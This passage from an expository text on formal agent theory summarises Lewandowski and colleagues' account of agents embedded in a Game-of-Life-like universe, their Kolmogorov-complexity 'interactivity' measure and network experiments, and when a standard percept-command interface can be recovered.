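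Each agent still has an interface with the rest of the universe. Agents send their commands simultaneously, and each then receives a percept that may contain information about what the others did. The agent predicts both commands and percepts, but its history is still an alternating sequence of the two.

### An agent inside a universal environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start from an environment that can simulate any computation and whose parts all follow the same local rule. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton that the environment simulates in a finite region. It has input, output and internal cells. One function determines its output and another determines its next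 internal state. Together, the two functions have the same form as Goodwin's control function.

An agent of this kind always has a limited memory, because its internal region is finite. Some behaviours, such as reporting perfect squares, are therefore impossible for it however large its region is. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer specifies the machine and its limits, whereas here the limits follow from the agent's place in the world.

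Instead of reward, Lewandowski and colleagues propose to measure "interactivity":

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here means the sequence of inputs and outputs. The second K is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that always repeats the same signal scores low because its future is simple even without the past. One that copies new coin tosses also scores low, since the past does not help to predict them. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Υ also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but applies it to environments rather than to behaviour.

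They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. Since K is uncomputable, their experiments use prediction errors instead. They tested neural networks whose only input was their own previous output. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and reached higher levels with more layers, but interactivity collapsed in networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear function. The experiments test the measure and the learning methods but not the account of embedding, because they did not simulate an agent inside a universal environment.

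Lewandowski and colleagues also give a condition under which the usual interface reappears. If, for some k, the input consists of exactly the outside cells that could influence the internal cells within k steps, then the agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory, and the rest of the world is equivalent to an ordinary environment that the agent only partly observes.

For a three-by-three block of internal cells in the Game of Life, the input for one step has to be the ring of 16 cells around the block. For two steps, it is the 40 cells in a ring two cells wide. If a designer counts only the cells on the left as input, a glider arriving from the right can change the memory without any percept, and the condition fails.

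If the whole ring counts as input, a glider from any side is a percept, even if it destroys the memory. The rule for updating the internal cells already covers this case, much as Goodwin's *effects* covers a burnt-out fuse. The interface then stays defined whatever the damage, but the controller's update function has to include the controller's destruction as a possible response to a percept.
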